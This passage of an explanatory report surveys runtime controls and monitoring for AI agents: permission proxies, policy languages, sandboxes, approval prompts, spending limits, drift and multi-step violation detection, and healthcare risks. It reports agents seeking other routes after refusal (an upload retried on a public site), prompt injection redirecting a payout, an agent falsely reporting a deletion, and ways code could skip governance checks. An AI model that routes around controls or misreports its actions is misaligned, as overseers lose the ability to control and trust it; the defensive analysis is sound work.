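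A narrow credential is useful only if the receiving service checks it. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a survey of 7,973 MCP servers on the public internet, more than 40% of which exposed tools without authentication.

### Filtering what an agent reads

A control can also act on a tool's result before the model receives it. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*, Gee Rittenhouse of AWS and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organization, recommend applying the user's permissions to each search. If an employee can't open a record through the normal application, an agent working for that employee shouldn't be able to fetch it either.

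In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) measured what this kind of filtering prevents and what drawbacks it has. They built a proxy, a program that sits between an agent and the services it uses. The proxy checks each request, then removes forbidden records, fields and passages from the response. The data owner sets the maximum access, and the agent's developer can only reduce it.

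Four models were tested on 71 tasks in imitations of Jira and ServiceNow, two systems that companies use to track work. A run counted as a failure if protected data reached the model, an exact protected value appeared in the answer, or a forbidden change went through.

| Outcome | No rules | Six rules in the prompt | Prompt rules and proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any failure | 63.3% | 57.6% | 0.2% |
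| Protected data reached the model | 55.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| Forbidden change completed | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Requested task fulfilled | 83.2% | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Allowed work fulfilled safely | 19.1% | 22.0% | 58.9% |

The prompt rules made the models more discreet in their answers but barely changed what they read or did. With the proxy, failures almost disappeared. Some tasks were variations on the same scenario, so Millstone and colleagues also calculated the difference with each scenario weighted equally. It was 41.2 percentage points, smaller than the table suggests but still large.

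The proxy also reduced the share of tasks that agents fulfilled from 79.1% to 60.9%. Some of this loss was intended. Twelve tasks could not count as fulfilled because ten required something the policy forbade and two had to wait for approval. These tasks could account for up to 17 of the 18 percentage points lost. Only five tasks needed no intervention, and agents fulfilled 90% of those, but that is too few tasks to estimate how often the proxy would obstruct ordinary work.

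In a comparison that used only Claude Sonnet 4.6, the failure rate was 58.6% when a second model reviewed the agent's messages and zero when the proxy was used. The reviewer did worse because it read each message only after the agent had received the data or made the change.

A language model judged whether tasks were fulfilled, and no human checked its judgments. The counts of leaks and forbidden changes are more reliable because they come from recorded traffic. Millstone and colleagues work for Redpanda, which runs a fuller version of the proxy in production. Even with the proxy, in a few runs an agent worked out a protected value from information that the policy allowed it to read.

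### The work of writing rules

These checks all require someone to write down what an agent may do, which can take a lot of work. A filter can't remove salaries from a response unless someone has specified which field contains them. Millstone and colleagues cite a 2026 count in which only 234 of 1,856 tools on 100 popular MCP servers declared the structure of their output. For the rest, a deployer who wants to filter results has to describe the output structure and update the description whenever the tool changes.

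Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026), in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, argue that common policy languages are also too simple. These languages can allow or deny an action, but they have no direct way to attach a duty to it, such as telling the head of security after installing software. A rule against reading a category of sensitive records has to list each type of record, and it doesn't cover a new type until someone updates the list. Denying access by default would protect the new type, but it would also block people with a good reason to read it.

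Joshi and colleagues' prototype, AgenticRei, can attach duties and apply one rule to a whole category. Someone must still sort each record type into the right category, and the researchers concede that writing such policies takes expertise in both governance and logic.

Companies can also weaken good rules over time. Joshi and colleagues describe a pattern in which a company removes an agent's confirmation steps and raises its limits little by little, until the agent has high-risk powers under oversight designed for a cautious trial. They sensibly propose treating each increase as a formal policy change that someone must authorize.

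### Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit

Microsoft released a free set of runtime controls on April 2, 2026. *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026) describes seven packages. The most important one checks each action against written rules before the action runs. Others give agents verifiable identities, stop an agent in an emergency, or suspend work when errors build up. The toolkit can also require several people to approve an action.

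The announcement lists integrations with LangChain, LangGraph and several other frameworks, but not with AutoGPT or GitHub Copilot. The toolkit connects to LangChain through callbacks, which Mellafe Zuvic found unreliable for blocking calls. Developers should therefore test that a tool does not run when the toolkit denies the call.

Microsoft presents this toolkit as secure by default, but according to Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries*, it allows every action if a developer forgets to load any rules. The dashboard may still show the agent as "governed". Microsoft credits Periculo's red-team analysis, a test in which outsiders look for weaknesses, with identifying this risk. For production, Microsoft recommends a strict mode that refuses any action no rule allows. The toolkit also refuses an action if an error occurs while it is checking the rules.

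Microsoft lists other gaps in the toolkit. It doesn't detect sequences of actions that are each permitted but harmful together. It also doesn't withdraw credentials between tasks, so an agent that received an email token for one task may still have it during the next. The advertised time of under 0.1 milliseconds covers only the rule check. Messages between agents on different machines take 5 to 50 milliseconds, which is still short.

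*AgentKernel* (2026), which proposes a rival design, objects that the toolkit runs in the same process as the agent. Code running there could change the rules or skip the check when calling a tool. This is a serious problem for an agent that can execute code in that process, but less so for one that can only propose calls from a fixed list, because the model then has no direct way to alter the software around it. A separate program, such as Millstone and colleagues' proxy, avoids the problem if the agent has no other connection to the service.

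There is little outside evidence on the toolkit. *Agent Governance Toolkit*, an assessment by the consultancy Rubinlake, reports that independent testers found 15 ways around the toolkit, although they considered its architecture sound on paper. Rubinlake had no production deployments to cite and recommends a limited trial on one non-critical agent. It also notes that changing a rule means editing a file, running tests and deploying the result, so a company's lawyers and compliance staff depend on its engineers.

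### Sandboxes and network limits

A sandbox restricts an agent at the level of the operating system and the network, whichever tool the agent uses. This is especially useful when a command doesn't reveal what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. A person or a rule that checks only the command can't predict the result. But the script can't delete the user's personal folder if the sandbox has no access to it, and it can send data only to the few approved hosts that the sandbox can contact.

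Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but "high-maintenance", because each new capability needs configuring. If an agent needs a database, for example, the programmer has to allow the connection in the sandbox, and may be tempted to remove the sandbox instead. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that running commands in a sandbox without approval is safe only if the sandbox is configured correctly.

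A correct sandbox also has to let the agent do its job. A sandbox that allowed connections to Railway would not have stopped the PocketOS deletion, because the deletion was a single request to Railway's API.

### Human approval

A person can catch a mistake that no rule anticipated, but only if they pay attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of this with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks without knowing which behavior the study measured. In each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the usual one in a single permission prompt. The testers refused it only 13.6% of the time. They caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline is consistent with approval fatigue, in which people stop examining what they approve.

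Anthropic's alternative, a classifier that uses a model to judge each action automatically, blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published the comparison when it made this classifier the default, so it had a commercial interest in the result. The testers also had none of their own code at risk and may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

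Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, but this rate alone proves little because most prompts are for harmless commands. Many users also turn the prompts off, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with approvals bypassed.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports about agents and files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had approved actions automatically. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) studied 16 people and found that only three read permission prompts carefully, while 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. That sample is too small to give a reliable rate.

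People do better in some settings. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people from outside the software industry as they supervised a simulated assistant for a day of errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions in plain language, seven of which went beyond the user's request, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones. This rate can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 13.6%, because Yan's participants saw few prompts, and more than a third of those prompts concerned unrequested actions.

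Yan also tested whether writing rules in advance would make people safer. Thirty-five participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to decide when the assistant was about to act, and they usually approved. The share of overreach they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than among people who decided on every action. Participants had personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group.

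These results need some caution because an unrequested action isn't always harmful, and nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. Yan also recruited some of the rule-writing group later, without random assignment. Still, the study shows why an "ask" rule shouldn't count as a block.

Users may think harder about approvals if they are asked to make a few larger decisions instead of many small ones. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they review but only 3% of individual permission requests. However, a plan may leave out important details, such as the account number in a step to "update the bank details".

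The prompt should therefore contain the information the person needs to make a decision. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that this information may lie outside the action. A payout prompt could show the old and new accounts side by side and state whether anyone has verified the new one. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests showing whether an action can be undone and requiring extra confirmation when it can't. It also warns against treating repeated approval as trust, since a tired user may choose one of Copilot CLI's broader approvals just to keep working.

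Software then has to run exactly the call that the person approved. Millstone and colleagues describe a design in which a held call waits where the agent can't change it or forge an answer. If nobody responds in time, the call is refused. Their test didn't cover the full approval system used in production.

### Spending and rate limits

A limit on each payment doesn't limit the total. If an agent can issue refunds of up to $100, then 50 refunds can cost $5,000. Idempotency doesn't prevent this, because the refunds are separate payments. A daily limit of $500 would stop the agent after five refunds of $100.

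To enforce a daily limit, software has to keep a reliable running total that the agent can't change. If several agents issue refunds from the same account, they need to share that total. Redpanda's production system has such limits, but the released version that Millstone and colleagues tested does not.

Rittenhouse and Johnson recommend circuit breakers, which suspend an agent as soon as it crosses a threshold instead of waiting for a person to confirm the problem. A low threshold also stops legitimate work. For example, a shop that sold a faulty batch may need to issue 50 refunds in one day, and someone then has to raise the limit.

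These limits help with harm that builds up, such as runaway messages, repeated refunds or a growing cloud bill, but they don't stop a single destructive action. PocketOS lost its database to one request, which almost any rate limit would have allowed.

### Reversible operations

If nobody stops a harmful action, the deployer may still be able to reverse it. Rittenhouse and Johnson advise keeping unalterable backups in storage that the agent can't access with its credentials. PocketOS's backups were in the volume that the agent deleted.

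A delay can also work, such as the 48-hour wait Railway now has before deletion. A payment company could wait a day before sending money to a new account and notify the merchant in the meantime. This helps only if the merchant reads the notice and the agent can't cancel the delay or delete the message.

Whether an action is reversible can depend on circumstances. A command that resets a programmer's files is harmless when all the work has been saved in the repository, but otherwise it can destroy hours of work. Anthropic's classifier now receives the repository's current state before it classifies such a command.

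Microsoft's toolkit supports compensating actions, which are later steps that counteract an action that can't be directly undone. For example, an agent that books the wrong hotel room can cancel the booking, perhaps for a fee. But no compensating action can make someone forget a private email, so controls against disclosure have to work before the data leaves the system.

### Other routes to the same action

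An agent that is refused may look for another way to finish its task. *Let the Agent Do It?* describes this as part of how agents work. In one case at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked the attempt, but a rule covering only the internal drive would not have.

The payout check has the same weakness if it guards only `update_payout_account`. An agent that also has a general tool for web requests, such as the HTTP blocks on the AutoGPT platform, could send the change directly to the payment service if it can use the merchant's key. Deployers can prevent this by keeping the key inside the program that performs the check, as Millstone and colleagues do with their proxy. The payment service then refuses any request that bypasses the check, because the request lacks a valid key.

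## What can monitoring detect, and what does it miss?

Monitoring can detect patterns that a check on a single call can't, such as an agent reading confidential data and then emailing an outsider. It misses whatever the software doesn't record, and it often raises the alarm after the action has finished. Published detection rates are high, but they come mostly from synthetic tests run by the systems' designers. When harmful actions are rare, even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms.

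### What a useful record contains

Suppose an injected instruction leads the shop's support agent to change the merchant's payout account. An ordinary server log might record that at 14:02 a program with a valid key sent a request to the payment service, which accepted it in 80 milliseconds. Nothing in that entry looks wrong. An investigator would need a fuller record, such as this invented one:

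| Field | Entry for the payout change | What it helps establish |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | Support agent, version 12 | Whether someone had altered the agent |
| Task | Answer ticket 881 | Whether the action belonged to the task |
| Inputs read | Ticket 881, order history | Where the instruction came from |
| Tool and arguments | `update_payout_account`, `acct_ATTACKER_999` | What the agent tried to do |
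| Authorization decision | Allowed, no rule applied | Whether a control failed or was missing |
| Result | Payment service lists the new account | Whether the change took effect |
| Responsible person | The manager who runs the support agent | Who can explain or reverse the change |

The result should come from the payment service, because an agent's own report can be wrong. In the study by Shapira and colleagues, an agent named Ash wrongly reported that it had deleted an email.

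An agent's version matters because its instructions and tools change over time. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, suggest computing a hash, a short fingerprint, of each agent's definition and comparing it with the registered hash before every task. They also suggest recording which version of the rules was in force, so that an auditor can reproduce each decision. Two of them work for Kyvvu, which builds a product of this kind.

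Monitoring can also record what happens between tool calls. *MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework developed at Barclays and Columbia University that records "cognitive" events, such as setting a goal or reading from memory, as well as tool calls and messages between agents. Its designers argue that most violations begin with the cognitive events, which server monitoring doesn't capture.

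How much MI9 can record depends on the agent framework it monitors. It connects to LangChain through callbacks, which the paper describes as providing "comprehensive behavioral monitoring". However, the paper's integration table lists only "limited cognitive events" for LangChain and no adapter for AutoGPT or GitHub Copilot. A goal that a model writes down is also generated text, and may not explain what the agent does next.

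### How closely to watch each agent

MI9 sets the level of monitoring with an Agency-Risk Index, which has three dimensions: autonomy, adaptability and continuity. Each has four criteria, scored from 0 to 3, so a dimension can earn at most 12 points. The index is the average of the three dimensions:

ARI = (autonomy/12 + adaptability/12 + continuity/12) / 3

The shop's support agent might score as follows:

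- **Autonomy, 5 points:** it makes branching plans of four or more steps (2), adjusts its goals within fixed limits (1), uses tools in a set order (1) and needs approval for external actions (1).
- **Adaptability, 3 points:** it has a fixed strategy (0) and doesn't learn from results (0), but it has prepared responses to known changes (1) and adapts to different kinds of customer (2).
- **Continuity, 6 points:** it keeps selected memories (2), tracks customers' preferences across sessions (2), follows its progress on the current task (1) and remembers standard procedures (1).

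The index is (5/12 + 3/12 + 6/12) / 3, or about 0.39. That puts the agent in the second of four tiers, which covers values above 0.25 and up to 0.50. Agents in higher tiers get more frequent monitoring.

None of the 12 criteria measures how much damage the agent's tools could do, so giving this agent the `update_payout_account` tool wouldn't necessarily change its score. MI9 factors possible financial loss into its choice of response to a violation, but a deployer who relied on the index alone could give too little monitoring to a simple agent with a dangerous tool.

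### Violations that take several steps

An agent may have good reasons to read a customer database and send email. If it reads confidential records and then emails an outsider, the two permitted actions together may be a leak. A fixed list of permissions can't distinguish this from harmless uses of the same tools.

Kaptein and colleagues therefore propose policies on paths, under which an agent's permission to act depends on what it has already done. Each policy takes as input the agent's identity, its path so far, the action it proposes and a record shared by all the company's agents. It returns a number from 0 to 1, meant as the probability that the action would break the policy's rule.

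One of their policies covers data leaving the company. Suppose the shop labels its data from 0 (public) to 4 (most sensitive). When an agent proposes an external message, the policy divides the highest level the agent has read by the maximum, 4. An email from an agent that has read only public data gets 0/4, or 0. The same email to the same address gets 3/4, or 0.75, if the agent has read a level 3 record.

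The shared record covers violations that no single agent's path reveals. In a bank, an advisory agent might read about a confidential deal and then delegate work to a trading agent on the other side of an information barrier. Together they could break the bank's rules even if each agent stayed within its own permissions.

Another policy requires human approval before a high-risk agent acts externally. As written, it checks only that an approval appears earlier in the path, so approval of one email would also satisfy the policy for a second email to someone else, unless the deployer ties each approval to a single action.

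Kaptein and colleagues combine the policies' scores into a single violation score:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ)

Here each π is one policy's score. If ten policies each return 0.1, the total is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65. The software might then block an action that no single policy would have blocked. The formula also treats the policies as independent, although several may be based on the same fact. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge the first problem and recommend recording a new policy's decisions for a while before enforcing them.

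The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. Kyvvu's product currently treats the scores as severity ratings because nobody has enough labeled data to turn them into reliable probabilities. The product works with LangChain, LangGraph and Microsoft Copilot Studio.

A path policy can prevent a leak only if it runs before the email goes out. A company that uses another firm's agent and receives only the agent's logs may only be able to detect the leak afterwards.

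### A bank transfer as a state machine

MI9 can express a rule about several steps as a state machine, a program that is always in one of a fixed set of states and changes state when particular events occur. One of its examples requires a manager to approve each bank transfer:

1. The machine starts in an idle state.
2. When the agent calls the transfer tool, the machine moves to "pending approval" and starts a 60-second timer.
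3. If a manager's approval arrives in time, the machine moves to an accepting state and the rule is satisfied.
4. If the timer runs out first, the machine reports a violation.

Suppose the agent calls the transfer tool at 10:00:00. If no one approves the call by 10:01:00, the alarm goes off. The rule prevents an unapproved transfer only if the software holds the transfer during that minute. If the bank sends the money at 10:00:01, the alarm goes off 59 seconds too late. The paper doesn't mention a hold when it describes this rule, although elsewhere it requires approval before use and gives an example in which MI9 blocks a trade until a person authorizes it.

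The rule also doesn't match an approval to a particular transfer. If the agent requests two transfers within a minute, the rule might count the manager's approval of one as approval of the other. Including a transfer number in both records would fix this.

Late records also seem able to cause false alarms under this rule, although Wang and colleagues claim that records arriving out of order can make MI9 miss violations but never report false ones. If the manager approves at 10:00:40 but a network delay keeps the record from arriving until 10:01:05, the timer runs out and MI9 reports a violation that didn't happen.

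MI9 typically limits these patterns to fewer than ten events, which keeps them quick to run and easy for people to check. A fraud spread over 50 small steps would need a different kind of detection.

### Drift from normal behavior

Drift detection compares an agent's recent behavior with an earlier baseline. MI9 keeps a separate baseline for each goal, because an agent that switches from answering complaints to preparing a sales report should start using different tools. It looks for behavior that changes while the goal stays the same.

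MI9 compares event counts using Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. In bits, it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. If the support agent's calls are normally 90% lookups and 10% refunds, but this week the split is 70% and 30%, the divergence is about 0.047 bits. MI9 raises an alarm if the divergence exceeds a threshold, which it adjusts to how much the agent's behavior has varied in the past.

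The shift may have a harmless cause, such as the shop selling a faulty batch, so someone has to look into it. MI9 therefore treats drift as a reason for closer review, not as a violation. However, a single change to the payout account would barely affect the counts.

### Can a fully authorized agent become unsafe?

Marín and Chaudhary based their RiskGate system on the claim that an agent "can remain fully authorized and still become unsafe over time". An agent's permissions don't change when its behavior does, so a system that checks each request separately may miss the danger. RiskGate is meant to allow an action only when the agent's estimated capacity to act correctly exceeds the estimated hidden risk by a safety margin. Hidden risk consists of drift, unequal treatment of different groups, and harm that appears only across a sequence of actions.

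In one example, five transfers of $4,800 go to the same destination within 30 minutes. Each is below the $5,000 limit that would require a second approval, but together they total $24,000. The drift measure reaches only 0.00184 bits, below its alarm threshold of 0.085. A separate rule about sequences blocks the fifth transfer.

By then the loss is $19,200. The rule matches three or more transfers to one destination that are each below the limit but together reach it, so as written it would match at the third transfer, after a loss of $9,600. The paper doesn't explain why detection comes later. The example supports the idea that authorized actions can be harmful together, but it doesn't show an agent becoming unsafe over time, because an attacker is splitting up payments from the start.

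In the second example, a lending agent processes 500 applications, and the rejection rate for a minority group gradually rises from 12% to 38%. RiskGate's own adaptive threshold causes the rise, so the example shows drift in a control rather than in the agent. RiskGate's forecast also performs poorly. After 300 applications, it predicts that the system's overall health score will reach zero in about 1,219 more, but the fairness limit is only 181 applications away. A simpler limit on the gap between groups triggers the response instead. All the numbers in both examples are assumptions that Marín and Chaudhary put into their equations.

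They also claim that, at the rates of drift seen so far, an agent without adaptive controls will cross a safety limit within hundreds of operations of its first breakdown. One of their two sources, *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026), reports detectable drift after a median of 73 interactions and a fall in task success from 87.3% to 50.6%. But Rath simulated all 847 workflows and compared those with low and high scores on a stability index that itself counts errors and human corrections, so some link between low scores and failure was built in.

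Their other source is the two-week study by Shapira and colleagues, in which people prompted most of the agents' actions. The failures it recorded are good evidence that permission to use a tool doesn't make every use safe, but weak evidence that agents drift gradually.

Marín and Chaudhary say they haven't measured RiskGate's detection or false-positive rates. When they compared its design with the 11 failures in the study, they rated its coverage as high for two, partial for eight and low for one. Their claim that permissions alone don't make an agent safe is well supported, unlike their stronger claim that working agents predictably decay within hundreds of operations.

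### Containment after an alarm

Shutting down an agent immediately can cause harm of its own. Wang and colleagues give the example of a trading agent stopped halfway through its work, which may leave the bank exposed to losses that the next trade would have offset. MI9 therefore has four levels of containment:

- Under closer monitoring, the agent keeps working, but a person reviews its high-risk decisions.
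- Under planning intervention, it can finish its current task but can't start new plans until someone reviews it.
- Under tool restriction, it loses certain tools or gets read-only versions of them.
- In isolation, its tools return realistic results but have no effect on real systems.

If the agent has handed work to sub-agents, MI9 may need to restrict them too. Otherwise a sub-agent could still use a tool that its parent can no longer use.

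*Governance-Aware Agent Telemetry for Closed-Loop Enforcement in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Pathak and Jain, 2026) describes a similar system called GAAT. It has five levels of response: allow (0), alert (1), flag (2), redirect (3) and quarantine (4). Each type of violation has a base level, and the response rises by one level for every *k* recent violations. For example, if *k* is 2 and the agent has four recent violations, a violation with a base level of 1 gets a level 3 response (1 + 4/2). An agent with many violations in a short time goes straight to quarantine, where it loses all its tools until a person reviews the case.

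Like a spending limit, this counting works against repeated misbehavior but not against a single destructive action. To prevent a deletion like the one at PocketOS, the base level has to be high enough to block the first attempt.

### Test results for MI9 and GAAT

MI9's designers tested it on 1,033 synthetic scenarios, 362 of them without an attack. They compared it with Open Policy Agent, a program that applies written rules, using records from either OpenTelemetry, an open standard for monitoring software, or LangChain's LangSmith.

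Pathak and Jain tested GAAT on five LangChain agents that process orders for an online store. They ran 5,000 operations, 250 of which contained a deliberate violation, such as sending European customers' data to the wrong region. They compared GAAT with a central gateway, checks on each agent in the style of Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails, Amazon's Cedar policy language, and a monitoring dashboard.

| Test | System | Violations detected | Violations blocked | Reported false-positive rate |
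|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI9 | MI9 | 99.81% | 57.8% | 0.0121% |
| MI9 | OpenTelemetry and Open Policy Agent | 93.98% | 11.6% | 0.0242% |
| MI9 | LangSmith and Open Policy Agent | 68.52% | 2.0% | 0% |
| GAAT | GAAT | Not given | 98.3% | 0.9% |
| GAAT | Central gateway | Not given | 89.4% | 1.8% |
| GAAT | NeMo-style checks | Not given | 78.8% | 4.2% |
| GAAT | Cedar | Not given | 76.8% | 2.5% |
| GAAT | Dashboard | Not given | 27.1% | 0% |

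The gap between 99.81% and 57.8% is the most useful result for MI9, because it means the system detected many violations without stopping them. However, one Gemini model wrote the scenarios, another wrote the monitoring logs, and the first then scored them, so the results may reflect how a language model expected each system to respond more than how working software would.

Wang and colleagues calculate MI9's false-positive rate by dividing false alarms by all detections, rather than by all harmless actions, as is usual. If the 0.0121% rate is an average over the 1,033 scenarios, a single scenario with one false alarm among eight detections would produce it. The figure can't be used to estimate how often MI9 would interrupt ordinary work.

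GAAT's results have a timing problem. Pathak and Jain count a violation as prevented only if GAAT blocked it before the operation finished, but they measure GAAT's median response time of 127 milliseconds from the end of the operation. They may be measuring from the end of an earlier step than the one that caused harm, but the paper doesn't explain this. They also credit the dashboard with preventing 27.1% of violations, although it had no automatic enforcement and took 15.2 seconds to detect violations.

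Pathak and Jain prefer a higher figure, 99.7%, from 12,000 traces collected over 48 hours without deliberate violations. GAAT missed about 37 violations in that test, or 0.3% of all traces, so the 99.7% seems to include traces with no violation to prevent. If 5% of the traces had contained a violation, GAAT would have prevented about 94% of the violations.

GAAT's advantage over the other systems is still plausible. In one case, an order agent passes European customer data to a shipping agent, which forwards it to an analytics agent in the United States. A check on each handover can miss this transfer, because neither handover reveals both the data's origin and its final destination. GAAT tracks the data along the whole route. The other systems didn't receive that tracking information, so the test supports recording the route but doesn't establish that GAAT's other parts are better.

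### False alarms when harm is rare

GAAT's test probably contained far more violations than a well-run company would see. The table below shows a hypothetical company whose agents take 10,000 actions a day and whose detector catches 98.3% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.9% of harmless ones.

| Share of actions that are harmful | Harmful actions | Caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
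|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, as in GAAT's test | 500 | 492 | 86 | 85% |
| 0.1% | 10 | About 10 | 90 | 10% |
| 0.01% | 1 | About 1 | 90 | 1% |

The detector is equally accurate in every row, and only the number of harmful actions changes. When 0.1% of actions are harmful, staff get about 100 alarms a day, which take five hours to review at three minutes each. Staff may start dismissing them out of habit, as people do with approval prompts.

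Small differences in the false-positive rate therefore greatly change how many alarms are false. Pathak and Jain report a rate of 0.9% in their main comparison but 0.14% in another table with the same share of violations. At the lower rate, the middle row would have only 14 false alarms a day, and about 41% of all alarms would be real.

Graduated responses can make false alarms less disruptive. When Pathak and Jain limited GAAT to allowing or denying an action, its false-positive rate rose from 1.1% to 8.9%, because borderline cases became refusals. An alert or a short hold would have been enough for many of them. But a weak response to a real attack leaves the agent free to continue, so the deployer has to decide which actions need a response before a person can review them.

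### Missing records and private data

An agent or an attacker may leave events out of the log or add false ones. GAAT signs each record cryptographically, which shows which program sent it and that nobody has altered it since. The signature doesn't prove that the contents are true, and an attacker who steals the agent's key can sign false records.

Missing records are harder to detect because there is nothing to inspect. GAAT learns the usual sequence of events for each type of agent and raises an alarm when a sequence looks unlikely. In tests it detected 92.3% of omissions, compared with 71% for an earlier version that only counted events. It first needed about 8,000 normal traces, collected over 12 hours. It still had trouble with unfamiliar sequences, such as an agent retrying a failed step in a new way.

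The deployer also has to decide what happens when a record looks forged. GAAT can refuse high-risk operations until it has verified them. In tests, this let through 1.3% of forgeries, compared with 18.4% when operations could continue, but it reduced availability by 8.2%. Refusing makes sense for a change of payout account, but continuing with an alert is probably better for a request to count complaints.

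A complete record is also a risk. The log may need to store a customer's complaint, including an address and payment details, to show what the support agent read. Anyone who can search the logs can then read data that the shop's database would not let them see. Kaptein and colleagues suggest keeping two sets of records. Auditors could see the tool names, decisions and rule versions, while only incident investigators could open the full inputs and results. The shop would also have to set a date for deleting the full contents, after which investigators might be unable to find the text that misled the agent.

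## Why does this matter in healthcare?

An agent with access to medical records can expose a patient's private data or contribute to the wrong treatment, and a hospital may be unable to undo either. Most agents in health organizations today do administrative work, though some now prepare charts and queue orders. In simulation studies, the best model failed more than half of a set of realistic physician tasks, and text planted in a record often changed models' medical decisions. None of these studies recorded an injured patient. US privacy law covers agents that handle patient data but has no rules specific to them.

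### Live uses, pilots and plans

Hospitals have gone furthest with administrative agents. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems scale AI agents*, Intermountain Health, a 33-hospital system, has an agent that sorts all its incoming IT requests and others that cancel, reschedule and confirm appointments. Executives elsewhere were more cautious about using agents in clinical care. Mass General Brigham had not broadly deployed autonomous clinical agents, and Eric Shelley of Northwestern Medicine said that in high-stakes clinical work "we're still in the first inning". HonorHealth uses agents for follow-up after discharge and for testing before surgery, but hasn't yet expanded them beyond the departments that started with them.

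AI documentation tools are already common. More than 300 health systems use AI summaries of patient charts from Epic, a leading maker of electronic health record software, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation*. Epic's charting tool also drafts the clinician's note and queues up orders. TechTarget's *Epic doubles down on AI growth with rapid capability expansion* adds that another Epic tool reportedly cut by 42% the time Summit Health spends submitting prior authorization requests for medication. Prior authorization is an insurer's approval of a treatment before the patient receives it.

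Some healthcare agents now do more than draft text. Advocate Health runs autonomous agents that prepare charts for inpatient pharmacy and infusions, according to *Advocate Health, ECU Health See Early Wins with Agent Factory* (2026), Epic's account of its own customer. Amazon's agents for handling appointments and prescription refills became generally available in November 2026, as Pennic (2026) reports in *AWS Expands Amazon Connect Health with Agentic AI for 24/7 Patient Access*. Epic's agents can also read from and act in other companies' applications, according to Landi (2026) in *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps*. That gives them more outside text to read and more ways to act on it. Epic is still only exploring agents for routine visits, according to Diaz (2026) in *Epic explores AI agents for routine visits*.

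These accounts name vendors and products but not the frameworks behind them, so they don't show whether any hospital agent runs on LangChain. A programmer who uses GitHub Copilot on health software gives it access to code, not patient charts, but patient data is still at risk if the project contains passwords to a live system or real records, for instance as test data.

### A hypothetical order

In this invented case, a clinic builds an agent with LangChain's `create_agent` and gives it three tools for reading incoming documents, fetching lab results by record number, and drafting orders. The clinic adds no middleware. A doctor asks the agent to read a letter from an outside heart clinic about her patient (record number 48231) and draft any orders the letter calls for.

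1. The agent reads the letter. It recommends a potassium supplement if the latest result is low, and gives the record number as 48213. The heart clinic may have swapped two digits, or someone may have planted the wrong number.
2. The agent asks the lab tool for record 48213. The number has the right form, so LangChain runs the call. The tool returns another patient's name, address and potassium level, which is 2.9 and therefore low.
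3. The agent drafts a potassium order for the doctor's patient. Her own level is 5.4, which is already above the usual range, and more potassium could disturb her heart rhythm.
4. The doctor reads a draft that cites a low potassium result, and signs it.

The privacy failure happens in step 2, even if the other patient's name never appears in the draft. The clinical failure begins in step 3 and harms the patient only if she takes the supplement. A different control could act at each point:

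| Point in the task | What fails | Control that could act | Its limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the letter | The agent trusts an outside document | A check of the letter against the patient's own chart | It may miss an error that looks plausible |
| Fetching results | Privacy: the agent opens a stranger's record | Software takes the record number from the doctor's open chart, not from the model | It doesn't help if the doctor opened the wrong chart |
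| Drafting the order | Clinical safety: the order relies on another person's result | A rule that the order and the lab result must share a record number | Someone has to write such rules for each kind of order |
| Signing | Clinical safety: the doctor accepts a bad draft | An approval screen with the patient's own latest result beside the order | The doctor may sign out of habit |
| Afterwards | Both: nobody notices the mistake | An audit log of the records the agent opened | It can't undo the access or the dose |

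Taking the record number from the open chart is the best of these controls because it prevents both failures. The lab tool would return 5.4, and the agent would have no reason to draft the order. LangChain lets developers fill in an argument from stored state, but the clinic has to set this up.

*AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025) proposes a looser rule, under which a hospital's diagnostic agent could open only the records of patients assigned to the clinician who asked. This would prevent this mistake unless the doctor treats both patients. The paper also proposes giving the agent read-only access to records and requiring a clinician's approval for changes to treatment. Read-only access is safer, but it would prevent the agent from queuing orders, which is part of what hospitals want from these tools. Khan and colleagues haven't measured how well their proposals work.

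### Success in simulated record systems

*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 100 physician-reviewed tasks adapted from real consultations between primary care doctors and specialists. The agents worked in a simulated record system containing altered versions of real patients' records, and tasks took an average of 27 tool calls. Graders checked 670 intermediate steps, sometimes by looking in the system for the order the agent should have created.

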